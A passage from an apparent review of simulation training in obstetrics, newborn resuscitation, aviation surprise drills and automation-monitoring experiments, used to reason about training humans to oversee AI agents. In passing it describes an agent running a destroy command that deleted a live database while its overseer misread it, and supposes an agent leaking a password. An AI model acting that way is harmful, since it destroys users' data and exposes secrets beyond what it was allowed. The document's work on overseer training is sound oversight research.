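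*Effect of hands-on interprofessional simulation training for local emergencies in Scotland* (Lenguerrand, Winter and colleagues) covers 87,204 births, 1,291 of them with a low score. The rate of low scores was 1.32% before the training and 1.59% after it. Papageorgiou and colleagues therefore list the trial under "worsened outcomes", but the raw rates are a poor guide to the training's effect because most of the "after" births came later, when low scores were becoming more common anyway.

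After adjusting for that trend, the researchers obtained an odds ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.01). Because low scores were rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of their rates with and without training, so 0.79 means roughly a fifth fewer low scores with training. The interval just includes 1, which would mean no difference. When the researchers reran the analysis with the dates on which units had actually started, the apparent benefit disappeared, with an odds ratio of 1.01 (0.84 to 1.22).

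### Why the dates changed the answer

Both analyses classify each birth as "untrained" or "trained", but they classify some births differently. Suppose a unit was due to start training in October 2014 but held its first course in April 2015. The analysis by assigned date counts that winter's births as trained, although nobody on the ward had taken the course, while the analysis by actual date counts them as untrained.

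Suppose the unit happened to have a good winter, with ten low scores in 1,200 births while other untrained units averaged 16. An analysis by assigned date counts those months in the training's favour, while an analysis by actual date counts them as untrained, which makes the training look worse by comparison. For units that start early, using the actual date moves months from untrained to trained. A few such switches can matter because the average unit had only about three low scores a month.

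The two units that never started training add to the difference. The assigned-date analysis counts them as trained from the day they should have begun. The trial's protocol, *THISTLE*, restricted the actual-date analysis to units that had held at least one session.

The scheduled dates are preferable, even though no training happened on them, because chance largely determined them. The trained and untrained births should therefore be alike in other respects. The randomisation was imperfect, though. The protocol placed one unit in the first group because it had already sent people on the trainers' course, and it let units that could not release staff swap places with others of similar size. The actual dates show more accurately who had been trained, but the units helped choose them. A short-staffed ward might postpone its course and also have worse results, which would make the training look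 better than it was. If wards with worsening results hurried to start, the training would look worse than it was.

When training starts late or never happens, an analysis by assigned date normally understates a real benefit, because it counts untrained people as trained. Correcting the dates should then make the benefit look larger. In Scotland the benefit disappeared, so at least part of the 0.79 came from births that no training could have affected. Chance or differences between the units explain that part better than the course does.

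### Explaining the gap

The result was still poor in the analysis that left out the two units that never started, so those units can't be the main reason for it. The uneven content of the courses is a more likely explanation. Papageorgiou and colleagues describe units that dropped core parts of PROMPT, including sessions on monitoring the baby's heartbeat, and several local programmes had no shoulder dystocia training. The trial team could not measure what share of staff each unit trained, but thought the units were unlikely to have trained 90% to 95% within a year, the share reached in earlier successes.

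Something similar happened in Victoria, Australia, where eight units adopted PROMPT but only about half of the staff took the course. Across 43,408 births, fewer babies had low scores at one minute, but the rate at five minutes, which THISTLE measured, did not change.

Some evidence counts against this explanation. Scottish units that had been running the course for longer did no better, although more months of a thin course might not help much. Papageorgiou and colleagues also cite a Cochrane review of 11 trials of emergency training, in which the share of staff trained did not consistently predict success.

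They conclude that PROMPT works if hospitals use authentic materials, train whole teams together and repeat the course every year. But they work at or with a hospital that runs the course, and if every failure is blamed on a course that was not authentic, no trial can count against PROMPT. A health service that buys the course also has to rely on its own hospitals to deliver it, and Lenguerrand and colleagues tested it under those conditions.

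The choice of outcome matters too, because many things besides a trapped shoulder can cause a low Apgar score. In Linköping in 2012–15, eight babies out of 11,667 deliveries (about 0.07%) had both shoulder dystocia and a low score. The Scottish rate of low scores from all causes was 1.49%. If Scotland resembled Linköping, preventing every low score linked to shoulder dystocia would have cut the total by about 5%. According to its protocol, the trial was designed to reliably detect a fall of 35% or more.

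THISTLE didn't measure nerve injuries, so it doesn't refute the finding on them. But Southmead had also reported that the rate of low Apgar scores roughly halved after its course began, from 0.86% to 0.44%. The confidence intervals of both Scottish analyses exclude a halving. The breadth of this outcome can't explain why Scotland saw no such improvement, because the same outcome improved so much in Bristol.

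The remaining possible explanation is Bristol itself. Southmead's staff wrote the course for their own ward and kept teaching it for more than a decade, while a Scottish unit got four newly trained instructors and a box of materials. The developers also had an interest in the course's success. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Shoulder dystocia training improves neonatal outcomes* (2008) disclosed that Tim Draycott, one of the Southmead researchers, had been a consultant to the company that makes the PROMPT birthing simulator. But Draycott and several colleagues later helped run the Scottish trial and published its disappointing result, which is a good reason to trust their honesty.

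Other hospitals copy a programme because its first results were striking, and striking results are usually partly due to luck, so even a faithful copy would tend to do less well. The most likely explanation for the gap is both that the Scottish courses were weaker and that the original estimate was too high, at least for Apgar scores.

A Dutch trial comes closest to a randomised test of training for shoulder dystocia. It assigned maternity units to a day of team training at a simulation centre or to no such training. The odds of injury from shoulder dystocia halved (odds ratio 0.50, interval 0.25 to 0.99), but Dahlberg and colleagues cite the trial as a failure because complications as a whole did not fall. The interval only just excludes no effect, and this was one of several outcomes, but the result is consistent with those from Southmead and Helsinki.

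Trained teams in the Dutch trial also gave more large blood transfusions and more often used drastic procedures to treat bleeding, including removal of the womb. The researchers saw this as a change in practice that the course had encouraged. The teams may equally have lowered their threshold for intervening, and we can't tell from the counts alone how many of the extra interventions the mothers needed.

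An economic model based on the trial assumes the benefit shrinks after about three months. In the model, one refresher session on the ward prevents about eight bad outcomes per 1,000 deliveries, and three refreshers prevent about 11. Southmead kept its injury rate low with one course a year, but its staff also worked with colleagues who had practised the same manoeuvres.

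## Newborn resuscitation in Tanzania: one day of training against weekly practice

At Haydom Lutheran Hospital in rural northern Tanzania, midwives learned to resuscitate newborns in a one-day course and later practised for a few minutes each week, whereas the Bristol staff practised once a year. Research assistants in the delivery rooms recorded what the midwives did, day and night.

Most babies breathe on their own, or after someone dries them and rubs their back. The others need air from a bag and mask, ideally within a minute of birth. Haydom's staff ventilated 357 babies in the year from February 2010, which was about one a day for the ward but less than one a month for each of its roughly 35 midwives. This task resembles an overseer's more than freeing a trapped shoulder does, because the midwife has to judge within seconds whether a quiet baby will start breathing unaided.

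### A gain that stayed in the simulator

The American Academy of Pediatrics developed Helping Babies Breathe, a short course for hospitals with few staff and little equipment. Instructors taught it at Haydom in April 2010. Ersdal, Vossius and colleagues (2013) tested birth attendants on a mannequin seven months after the course and compared care at real births before and after it (*A one-day "Helping Babies Breathe" course improves simulated performance*).

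*Optimizing Helping Babies Breathe implementation in a resource limited setting* (Mduma, 2021) reports that the pass rate for a staged resuscitation rose from 18% to 74%. At real births, staff suctioned and ventilated about the same share of babies as before. The share they stimulated, by rubbing the baby's back to start its breathing, fell from 17.7% to 14.1%.

Forgetting can't explain this, because most of the attendants could still do the task on a mannequin after seven months. But staff did forget when the course spread to 15 regions of Tanzania. Right after the course, 87.1% passed a practical exam, but only 55.8% passed it four to six months later, according to *Newborn Resuscitation Practices and Outcomes in Rural Tanzania* (2026).

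Part of the explanation is that only half of Haydom's birth attendants could attend, and the instructors trained nobody at the hospital to continue the teaching, as Vossius, Lotto and colleagues (2014) report in *Cost-Effectiveness of the "Helping Babies Breathe" Program in a Missionary Hospital*. The delivery-room figures combine trained and untrained staff, which would make a real improvement look smaller but wouldn't make it look like a decline.

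The counts are also a crude measure of care. Less stimulation could mean that midwives neglected babies who needed it, or that they stopped rubbing babies who didn't. So although the study found no sign that care improved, it isn't good evidence that care got worse.

The share of midwives who reported feeling confident about resuscitating a newborn fell from 74% before the course to 19% afterwards, perhaps because the course showed them how much could go wrong. Judged by a confidence survey, the course would have looked like a failure, even though the pass rate in the simulator had quadrupled.

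### A few minutes a week

In February 2011, an instructor returned and trained a few of Haydom's midwives as trainers. These midwives gave their colleagues a one-day course and then ran short practice sessions on the ward. In *Frequent brief on-site simulation training and reduction in 24-h neonatal mortality*, Mduma, Ersdal and colleagues (2015) describe about three minutes of practice in pairs each week and a 40-minute session each month. They compared the next 12 months with the previous 12, which included the original course.

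| | Feb 2010–Jan 2011 | Feb 2011–Jan 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Births | 4,894 | 4,814 |
| Babies stimulated | 14.5% | 16.3% |
| Babies suctioned | 13.0% | 15.8% |
| Babies ventilated | 7.3% | 5.9% |
| Deaths within 24 hours | 54 (11.1 per 1,000) | 34 (7.2 per 1,000) |
| Fresh stillbirths (death shortly before or during birth) | 79 (16.0 per 1,000) | 70 (14.5 per 1,000) |

A newborn's risk of dying within 24 hours fell by about a third (relative risk 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.98). The small change in stillbirths could easily be due to chance. Babies in the second year were slightly lighter and more were born by emergency caesarean, so easier births don't explain the fall in deaths.

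The fall in ventilation is surprising, since ventilation saves babies who aren't breathing. Mduma suggests that midwives were stimulating babies sooner and better, so fewer needed the bag. The figures for deaths and stillbirths are only a partial check on this, but they show no sign that midwives were withholding the bag from babies who needed it. Mortality among ventilated babies fell from 12.6% to 8.8%. If those percentages refer to the first 24 hours, they work out at about 45 deaths in the first year and 25 in the second, which accounts for the whole fall in deaths. About nine other babies died in each year, and stillbirths did not rise.

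A smaller share of the babies who still needed the bag died, which suggests that ventilation improved as well as stimulation. If only stimulation had improved, it would have rescued the mildest cases, and the babies left to ventilate would have been sicker on average, so a larger share of them should have died. But the numbers are small, and a count of ventilated babies can't show whether midwives chose the right ones or used the bag well.

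The study had no comparison hospital, and other things changed along with the mannequin. Trainers reviewed unusual rescues, gave regular feedback on survival, put posters above the resuscitation tables and urged midwives to call for help. The midwives also practised more in total. Three minutes a week comes to less than three hours a year, but the monthly sessions add eight hours, and the trainers had also given the midwives a full day's course. The Haydom study therefore can't show whether spreading practice out works better than doing the same amount at once.

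Mduma later followed about 26,000 births over six years and estimated that 150 more babies survived than would have at the baseline rate, or 250 after adjusting for the riskier births of later years. Survival dipped each year around the time experienced midwives left and new ones arrived who had not yet practised, then recovered some months later. This timing is consistent with a benefit from practice, but the ward also lost the departing midwives' clinical experience, which could also explain the dips. Both estimates depend on a single baseline year, 2010, and are too high if that year was unusually bad.

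### Steps that midwives still did late

In September 2016, Haydom introduced a mannequin that gives automatic feedback on ventilation. Midwives mostly practised on their own initiative and completed 688 skill sessions in 13 months. The hospital then asked four junior midwives, for no extra pay, to encourage their colleagues to practise, and midwives completed 8,451 sessions in 11 months. With about 20 midwives on the ward, that is more than one session per midwife per day. *Newborn resuscitation simulation training and changes in clinical performance and perinatal outcomes* (Vadla, Moshiro and colleagues, 2022) compared real resuscitations across the three periods.

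| | Old mannequin | New mannequin | New mannequin and encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from birth to first ventilation | 118 seconds | 100 seconds | 101 seconds |
| Ventilated babies whose ventilation began within a minute | 13.3% | 13.2% | 15.7% |
| Share of ventilation time lost to pauses | 27.9% | 19.1% | 15.7% |

Most of the improvement came before the large increase in practice. Mortality did not change once the researchers adjusted for a rise in risky births. The new mannequin gives feedback on how to ventilate, including head position, pauses, mask leaks, pressure and rate, but not on when to begin. That only partly fits the results, because leaks did not improve either, even though the feedback covers them.

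Haug, Holte and colleagues (2020), in *Video Analysis of Newborn Resuscitations After Simulation-Based Helping Babies Breathe Training*, studied 76 videos of real resuscitations by nurse-midwives in rural Tanzania who trained regularly. In most of them, the midwives spent too long on suction and stimulation, started ventilation late and then often interrupted it. Patterson, Ishoso and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed and interrupted ventilation with excess suctioning after helping babies breathe*, report the same faults among trained birth attendants in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

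Observers at Haydom timed these steps with an app in 2023, when the hospital expected every midwife to practise weekly. *Newborn Resuscitation Practices and Outcomes in Rural Tanzania* reports that staff ventilated 238 babies, starting a median of 82 seconds after birth, and only 32% of them within the first minute. The course teaches staff to rub the baby's back two or three times, but stimulation lasted a median of 77 seconds. Suction is meant for a blocked airway, yet staff suctioned two-thirds of these babies, for a median of 26 seconds. The median start of ventilation was about 22 seconds past the one-minute target, so skipping needless suction might have brought many of these babies close to it.

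The researchers had video of 21 of the babies who still needed bag ventilation ten minutes after birth. They judged ventilation ineffective for ten of them, seven of whom appeared to have their necks bent too far back. Five of those ten babies died within a day, compared with one of the 11 whose ventilation was effective. The sickest babies may also be the hardest to ventilate, so poor technique may not explain all of the difference.

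These midwives followed the steps they had learned, but they spent too long on gentle early ones such as rubbing the baby and delayed ventilation. An overseer who keeps asking an agent for explanations while it deletes files would be making the same mistake. The practice sessions may even encourage the delay, because someone who picks up a mannequin to practise ventilation already knows that it will need air. At a real birth, about nine babies in ten never need the bag, so rubbing a little longer always seems worth trying. Practising the decision to ventilate would require simulations in which some babies recover without help and others don't.

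The videos also change the interpretation of the 2015 results. Mduma and colleagues reported more suction as one of the ways weekly practice had carried over to the delivery room. Guidelines no longer recommend suction unless something is blocking the airway, so some of what carried over may have been an unhelpful habit.

Improvements may also fade when a programme stops. *Increase in newborns ventilated within the first minute of life* (Vadla et al., 2023) describes a programme of simulation and quality improvement during which ventilation of non-breathing newborns rose from 8.5% to 12.9%. In the years after the programme ended, the figure fell to 10.6% and then 9.4%.

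### Thirty hospitals and a bundle of changes

The largest test of this approach combined frequent simulation with several other measures. *Outcomes of a Program to Reduce Birth-Related Mortality in Tanzania* (Kamala, Ersdal and Moshiro, 2025) reports a stepped-wedge study, the staggered design used in the Scottish trial, of about 278,000 babies in 30 hospitals and other facilities with high death rates.

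| Deaths per 1,000 births | Before | After | Adjusted relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deaths during labour or within 24 hours of birth | 15.3 | 12.5 | 0.82 (0.73 to 0.92) |
| Newborn deaths within 24 hours | 6.4 | 3.9 | 0.61 (0.49 to 0.77) |
| Stillbirths during labour | 8.6 | 8.7 | 1.01 (0.87 to 1.17) |

This is much stronger evidence than a before-and-after study at one hospital. Staff sometimes record a baby who dies just after birth as stillborn, or the reverse, but relabelling can't explain the fall in the combined total. However, results varied substantially between the five regions, and 2 Minute Medicine's *Safer Births Bundle of Care reduces perinatal mortality in Tanzania* lists a short baseline period and suspected under-reporting of deaths among the study's limitations. Under-reporting would distort the result if its rate changed once the programme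 began.

Even if the whole fall is real, it was the result of a package. ISRCTN's *SaferBirths Bundle* (2020), the study's entry in a register of trials, lists its parts:

- a monitor for the baby's heart rate during labour
- a meter that displays the heart rate at birth
- a bag and mask designed to seal more easily
- the mannequin with automatic feedback, for short and frequent practice
- regular reports to staff on their own training and clinical results

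The programme also supplied 15 national facilitators, who trained for 13 days and then supported later training, according to *Healthcare Workers' Perceptions on the "SaferBirths Bundle of Care"*.

Stillbirths did not fall, which is weak evidence against the labour monitor, since better monitoring during labour should mainly prevent stillbirths. The benefit came after birth, when resuscitation skills matter, but the new bag and heart-rate meter are also used then. Mduma reports that randomised trials of new bags and labour monitors at Haydom found no significant improvement in babies' outcomes. That counts slightly against equipment as the main cause, although trials at one hospital could easily miss a modest effect on deaths.

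The mannequin's effect is harder to separate from that of the people who promoted it. At Haydom, midwives made little use of the new mannequin until four colleagues took charge of encouraging them, so facilitators help partly by getting midwives to practise. Reports on local results might also improve care without any simulation, for example by showing staff how late they usually start ventilation. Simulation probably contributed to the fall in newborn deaths, but the 39% reduction was measured for the whole bundle, and nobody can say how much of it three minutes a week with a mannequin would achieve alone.

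A trial could separate the effects of frequent simulation and of reports on a hospital's own results by randomly assigning hospitals to one, both or neither. Without such a comparison, a company that starts weekly drills and gives its overseers a better stop button in the same month won't know which change caused any fall in losses.

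## Airline pilots and emergencies they did not expect

Airline pilots in a simulator often know which emergency is coming. Airlines check them on standard scenarios, so they tend to practise those scenarios as they will appear in the check. Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested how well pilots apply this training when an emergency takes a different form.

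### The same emergency in an unfamiliar form

Their study, published in 2013, put 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a high-fidelity simulator. It used three events, which Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues (2023), in *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*, list:

- a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift
- low-level wind shear, a sudden change in the wind near the ground
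- an engine failure on take-off

*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that all 18 pilots first responded correctly to emergencies that matched the ones they had practised. The researchers then presented the same emergencies in situations that differed from those in training, and the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors.

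Casner and his colleagues concluded that predictable drills leave out the skill of recognising an emergency. In a real emergency, pilots have to recognise what is happening and then carry out the right response, but a pilot who knows that the next exercise is a stall can skip the first step. Geven said that people have to learn recognition skills. Casner advised varying the drills and sometimes taking pilots by surprise.

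The same gap could appear in training for overseers. A company might drill its engineers until they could all perfectly stop an agent that is deleting a live database, revoke its access and restore a backup. That drill would not have helped Grigorev, because he did not realise that he needed to intervene.

The study is evidence of the problem, but it could not show that varied drills help, because no group of pilots had trained with them. The unfamiliar versions may also have been harder in themselves. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* that Casner's team did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised.

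### Startle, surprise and reframing

Aviation researchers distinguish startle from surprise, which people often confuse. *Startle* is the body's reflex to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang, and begins within a few hundredths of a second. Diarra and colleagues report that it can disrupt simple movements for about three seconds and complex ones for up to ten, and impair thinking for 30 to 60 seconds. *Surprise* is a mismatch between what a person expects and what they perceive. It can build slowly, without any threat, and can be caused by the absence of an expected event.

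Surprise seems to be more common than startle. A search of US aviation incident reports from 1994 to 2013 found 902 that mentioned surprise and 134 that mentioned startle. Surprise is also likely to matter more to people who oversee agents, since a deletion reported in a line of text comes with no noise to startle them.

Psychologists call a person's current understanding of a situation a *frame*. It guides what they look at and how they interpret it. Changing to a different frame, or *reframing*, takes effort. Until people reframe, they may not think of the right procedure, however well they know it. Grigorev's frame was that the agent was removing duplicates, and the destroy command was consistent with that.

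Landman and Groen's team measured how much surprise impairs pilots' performance by giving 20 airline pilots the same stall twice, once expected and once not. The pilots first practised recovering from eight dangerous situations, four of them stalls, and repeated the last one until they got it right. Before the expected stall, the researchers told the pilots it would start as they crossed a landmark. Before the unexpected one, they said that a new part of the experiment, about illusions of motion, had begun. Just as the stall started, they asked the pilot to rate any motion sickness on a scale displayed beside the throttle.

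The team scored four parts of the standard recovery, such as pushing the nose down first. Fourteen of the 20 pilots got fewer of them right when surprised, and five of those got three fewer. No pilot got more right when surprised. The pilots had practised stalls within the hour, so forgetting can't explain the difference. One pilot said afterwards that he had a different "mental image" of what was coming and "had to switch".

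All the pilots still recovered without a dramatic loss of height, so surprise made their recoveries less correct but didn't make them fail. Some of the effect may have come from the pilots looking away from their instruments, which makes the experiment a less pure test of surprise, although overseers get distracted too.

### Practice without warning

In 2018 several of the same researchers published a direct test of varied and unannounced practice, which Inside Science covered. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated small twin-propeller aircraft, quite unlike an airliner. If one engine loses power, the other pushes the aircraft into a turn and a roll, and below about 80 knots the pilot can no longer counter this with the controls.

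Both groups of ten flew 14 short practice runs with engine or rudder failures, about half an hour of flying in all. One group heard in advance what would fail and how to respond, and mostly repeated the same run. The other group heard only that something would go wrong, and learned the cause and remedy after their first attempt. The researchers kept changing the type of failure, its timing and the wind for this group.

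The surprise test took place at a different airport. The right engine slowly lost power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. To land safely, pilots had to keep their speed up or descend steeply with little power, which neither group had practised. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four others in the predictable group lost control in the air.

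That is a very large difference for half an hour of training, but the varied group did not clearly recognize the failures better. Both groups took about the same time to name the engine failure. The varied group named the rudder failure faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, and only 12 of the 20 pilots named it at all. The varied group found the events easier to understand and used the throttle better, so the varied practice seems to have taught pilots how an aircraft with uneven thrust behaves.

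Varied practice apparently did not make pilots better at handling surprises in general. In another surprise test, the airspeed indicator gave a false reading, a problem that neither group had practised, and the groups did equally well. By analogy, an overseer who practises many kinds of mistaken deletion might cope better with a new kind but be no better prepared for an agent that leaks a password.

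With ten pilots in each group, the true difference could be much smaller than nine against two. The researchers also moved three pilots between groups to balance their experience, and the test came soon after the practice. During training, the varied group took longer to identify the failures, so an instructor who judged the courses by how pilots performed in practice would probably have chosen the worse one. The trainees who learned to read CT scans from hard questions would have misled an instructor in the same way.

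Pilots can also be taught a routine for the first moments of any surprise. In a study described by the Flight Safety Foundation, some crews received a briefing and an hour of simulator practice in a fixed sequence: bring the nose to the horizon, set power to 80%, level the wings, analyse the problem, then decide. Gillen, who presented the results, concluded that such training can help startled pilots through the period when they can't think clearly. But the Foundation reports that in the high-altitude scenario, success depended most on whether the crew identified the problem. The equivalent for an overseer would be to pause the agent before trying to understand it. This would give the overseer more time to identify the problem, but they would still need to be able to recognise it.

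All of these experiments tested pilots in a simulator. Researchers use the term *quasi-transfer* for tests that give trainees a new task in the simulator they trained in. Simulator tests compare two kinds of practice fairly, because both groups take the same test. They can't show whether the advantage would hold when pilots are really afraid, or when an aircraft behaves differently from the simulator. Pilots in a simulator experiment also partly expect something to go wrong.

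The first two problems are probably smaller for people who oversee agents, because a staged run can appear on the same screen and in the same software as a real one. But keeping them from expecting trouble is just as hard as it is with pilots.

### Practising the wrong habit

Practice can also make people worse. The European aviation regulator uses the term *negative training* for training that "unintentionally introduces incorrect information or invalid concepts" and so could reduce safety. The best-known example is how airlines taught pilots to handle stalls.

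To end a stall, the pilot has to lower the nose so that air flows smoothly over the wing again, which loses height. But for decades, pilots practised recovering at the first warning of a stall with as little loss of height as possible. A pilot who is judged on height loss has a reason to keep the nose up and rely on engine power. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that height matters only once the stall has ended, and that full power can push the nose up further on aircraft with engines under the wings. According to an article on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) website (2022), the response that specialists now recommend contradicts the older technique, which some instructors were still teaching.

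The problem was partly that the drill rewarded the wrong behavior. An exercise for overseers could have the same flaw if it deducted points for every minute an agent was idle, because trainees would learn to keep the agent running while they investigated.

The crash that did most to change stall training happened in February 2009, when Colgan Air Flight 3407 stalled on its approach to Buffalo, New York. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* reports that the crew pulled back on the controls and overrode the automatic system that was pushing the nose down. The old drills may have contributed by teaching pilots to avoid losing altitude. But Diarra and colleagues describe the pull as an instinctive reaction to startle, and the Flight Safety Foundation reports that pilots typically pull back if they have never trained with that system. The crew's mistake may therefore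 have come as much from a lack of practice with the system as from the old drills.

After the crash, a new US law and a recommendation from accident investigators led to pilot training in full stalls as well as in the first warnings of a stall. The FAA issued new simulator standards in 2016 and required the full-stall exercises from March 2019, according to Aviation Week's *Safety Experts Emphasize On-Aircraft Upset Training*. Pilots now begin the standard recovery by disconnecting the autopilot and lowering the nose, and they add power only as needed.

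These changes created another risk of negative training. Simulators imitate normal flight well but can be inaccurate for a stalled aircraft, because manufacturers often lacked the data to model one. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that test pilots who have stalled the real aircraft, or a similar one, therefore have to evaluate the simulator, and that airlines can use simulators without the required modifications only for the approach to a stall. Flying magazine quotes the FAA's warning that full-stall training otherwise carries "the potential for negative transfer of training".

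A simulated agent could mislead trainees in a similar way. If it always froze when they pressed stop, they would come to expect that stopping an agent ends the incident, which was not true for Grigorev.

### Letting a failure develop

Pilots learn to react to the first alarm, but in full-stall training an instructor tells them to ignore several alarms so that they can practise recovering from a deep stall. Some training experts worried that this would teach pilots to respond late. *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?* (Landman, Mol and colleagues, 2023) tested this concern with two groups of 20 airline pilots.

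One group slowed the aircraft themselves, watched the warnings appear in order and recovered at a set point. The other group was shown a paused simulation of a stall that was about to begin or already under way, and had to recover as soon as the simulation started. Both groups then faced an unexpected stall caused by a gust of wind.

The pilots who had flown past the alarms reacted in 2.4 seconds on average and the others in 2.5 seconds, so the feared delay did not appear. With 40 pilots, the experiment could have missed a small delay, but it showed no sign of a serious one.

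In a separate test, the pilots had to say whether each of six situations was a stall. Those who had watched stalls develop did somewhat better, though the overall difference just missed statistical significance. The groups differed most clearly when the aircraft shook because it was flying too fast. Four pilots in the immediate-recovery group mistook this for a stall, compared with none in the other group.

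But the pilots who had watched stalls develop also felt more time pressure in the surprise test, and they lowered the nose more gently. Landman and colleagues could not tell whether the gentler response showed better control or hesitation. They measured many things without correcting for the number of comparisons, so any one of these differences could be due to chance. They recommend both exercises because watching a failure develop may teach people to recognise it, while taking over suddenly may teach them to act firmly.

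Both would be easy to stage with an agent. The trainee would follow a run from its first odd step to the damage in one exercise, and take over a run that was already going wrong in the other.

### In a real aircraft

The FAA also funded experiments that used real flights to test simulator training for *upsets*, in which an aircraft enters an unexpected position that threatens loss of control. *An Experiment to Evaluate Transfer of Low-Cost Simulator-Based Upset-Recovery Training* (Rogers, Boquet and colleagues, 2009) compared two groups of student pilots. One group received ten hours of classroom teaching and ten hours on Microsoft Flight Simulator, a program for ordinary desktop computers, and the other received neither.

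In the test, students closed their eyes while a safety pilot put a real aircraft into an upset, then opened them and tried to recover while losing as little height as possible. In the first round, trained students handled several controls better but did not lose less height than untrained students. The researchers improved the course, putting more emphasis on large, quick control movements, and ran a second round in a different aircraft with 25 trained and 26 untrained students.

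In *An Experiment to Evaluate Transfer of Upset-Recovery Training*, Leland, Rogers and colleagues (2009) then added a third group of 25 students, who split their simulator time between the desktop program and a centrifuge, a machine that spins to reproduce the forces of flight.

| Average height lost, in feet | No training | Desktop simulator | Desktop and centrifuge | Best result while safety pilots trained |
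|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nose low, upright | 728 | 565 | 600 | 220 |
| Nose high, upright | 340 | 331 | 213 | gained 50 |
| Nose low, upside down | 1,069 | 949 | 885 | 350 |
| Nose high, upside down | 465 | 382 | 368 | gained 30 |

Desktop training clearly reduced the loss of height in the two nose-low upsets. The skills transferred from a cheap simulator to an aircraft, though the trained students had also flown more beforehand, an average of 201 hours compared with 161. The trained students were still far from expert. In the upside-down, nose-low upset, the safety pilot had to take over from six trained students and eight untrained ones, and the averages exclude those attempts.

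The centrifuge added little, doing significantly better than the desktop program in only one of the four upsets. It was not fully tested, because motion sickness and other problems cut the planned five hours to about two and a half, and some students waited up to four weeks for their test flight. Two of the researchers worked for the company that makes the centrifuge, so they had no obvious reason to understate its value. The result fits the medical comparisons, in which costly simulators taught little more than simple ones.

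Some of the benefit may not have required a simulator. *The benefits and limitations of ground-based upset-recovery training for general aviation pilots* (2016), a follow-up, found that classroom teaching alone also improved recoveries in the real aircraft. Results for airline pilots are less encouraging. Leland and colleagues cite a study by Valerie Gawron, who used a modified Learjet to test five groups with different amounts of upset training and aerobatic experience and found no significant difference between them.

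The student pilots also knew that an upset was coming, so they had to work out which way up they were, but not whether anything was wrong. The flights therefore tested response much more than recognition. The Dutch experiments included surprise, but they tested pilots only in a simulator.

In *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation*, 11 of 13 participants said that training helps pilots recognise when they have lost their sense of the aircraft's position or motion. This is weak evidence, because participants could only describe the episodes they had noticed, and the dangerous ones are those that a pilot never recognises. A company can stage agent failures and count how many its overseers miss, which is much safer than stalling an airliner without warning the crew.

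## Operators who saw their automation fail during training

Since the mid-2000s, psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology have staged failures of an automated aid during training to test whether people then check the aid more carefully. Of the older research on training, theirs comes closest to overseeing an agent. Participants supervised a system that was usually right, and they could check its advice against the underlying data but did not know which advice would be wrong.

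### A task in which checking can be counted

Participants ran the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft, which automatically kept oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within safe limits until a valve blocked or a sensor failed. An automated aid then raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The repair took 60 seconds and worked only if the diagnosis was right. Participants also had two smaller tasks, recording a reading every minute and clicking on an icon whenever it appeared, so checking the aid took time away from those tasks.

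The aid can fail by not reporting a fault (a *miss*) or by reporting a fault but giving the wrong cause (a *misdiagnosis*). Participants could catch either failure by checking the tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent values, but they had to click on each reading to see it, and it disappeared after ten seconds.

The computer logged every click, so the researchers could measure how much people checked. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) explain in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that two to four readings are enough to verify most diagnoses. A participant who opened three of the four readings needed before approving a diagnosis scored 75%. This score measures complacency at every decision, including the many in which the aid is right, instead of inferring it from the few failures that people overlook. An employer could similarly log whether overseers open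 a changed file before they approve a command that depends on it.

In the most automated version of the task, the aid carries out the whole repair once the participant approves its diagnosis. Someone overseeing a coding agent that proposes a command and waits for approval is in much the same position.

### Warned about failures, or shown them

The first of the Berlin training experiments had 24 participants. The researchers told everyone that the aid could fail. One group also saw it give wrong diagnoses during training, while the other group had only the warning. Both groups then worked with an aid that gave correct diagnoses for some time before it gave a wrong one.

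Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey report in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* that participants who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked later ones more thoroughly than participants who had only been warned about them. Since both groups had heard the warning, the difference must come from something the experience added. It may have given participants a more vivid sense of risk, or practice in finding a fault's real cause after the aid had named the wrong one.

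More checking did not eliminate errors. Five participants across the two groups (21%) still followed the wrong diagnosis, and they had tended to check less all along. Five cases are too few to show how much the training reduced errors, so the experiment is better evidence of the training's effect on checking.

Surprisingly, the logs also showed that when there was no alarm, participants who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses looked at the system no more often than the others. They had apparently learned to doubt the aid's reports, but not to suspect that it might miss a fault.

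### Practice with a silent aid

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey therefore ran a companion experiment in which the aid failed by staying silent. They recruited 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded for not following instructions. The students spent four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand. On another day they trained with the aid for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. The aid missed two of the faults for one group and caught all ten for the other. The researchers again told the students that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it.

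The students wrote down each fault they noticed, and every 20 minutes the experimenter told them how many they had found. Without that feedback, a student who overlooked a fault the aid was set up to miss would have taken the lack of an alert as further evidence that nothing was wrong.

The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

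| | Only warned | Met two misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who overlooked the first miss | 80% | 18% |
| Students who overlooked the second miss | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings opened before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The first two rows show a large benefit. Students who had experienced misses in training looked at the system about a third more often when nothing seemed wrong, and far fewer of them overlooked the first silent fault. The percentages represent eight students out of ten in one group and two out of 11 in the other, so the true difference could be much smaller. Still, a difference this large would rarely arise by chance.

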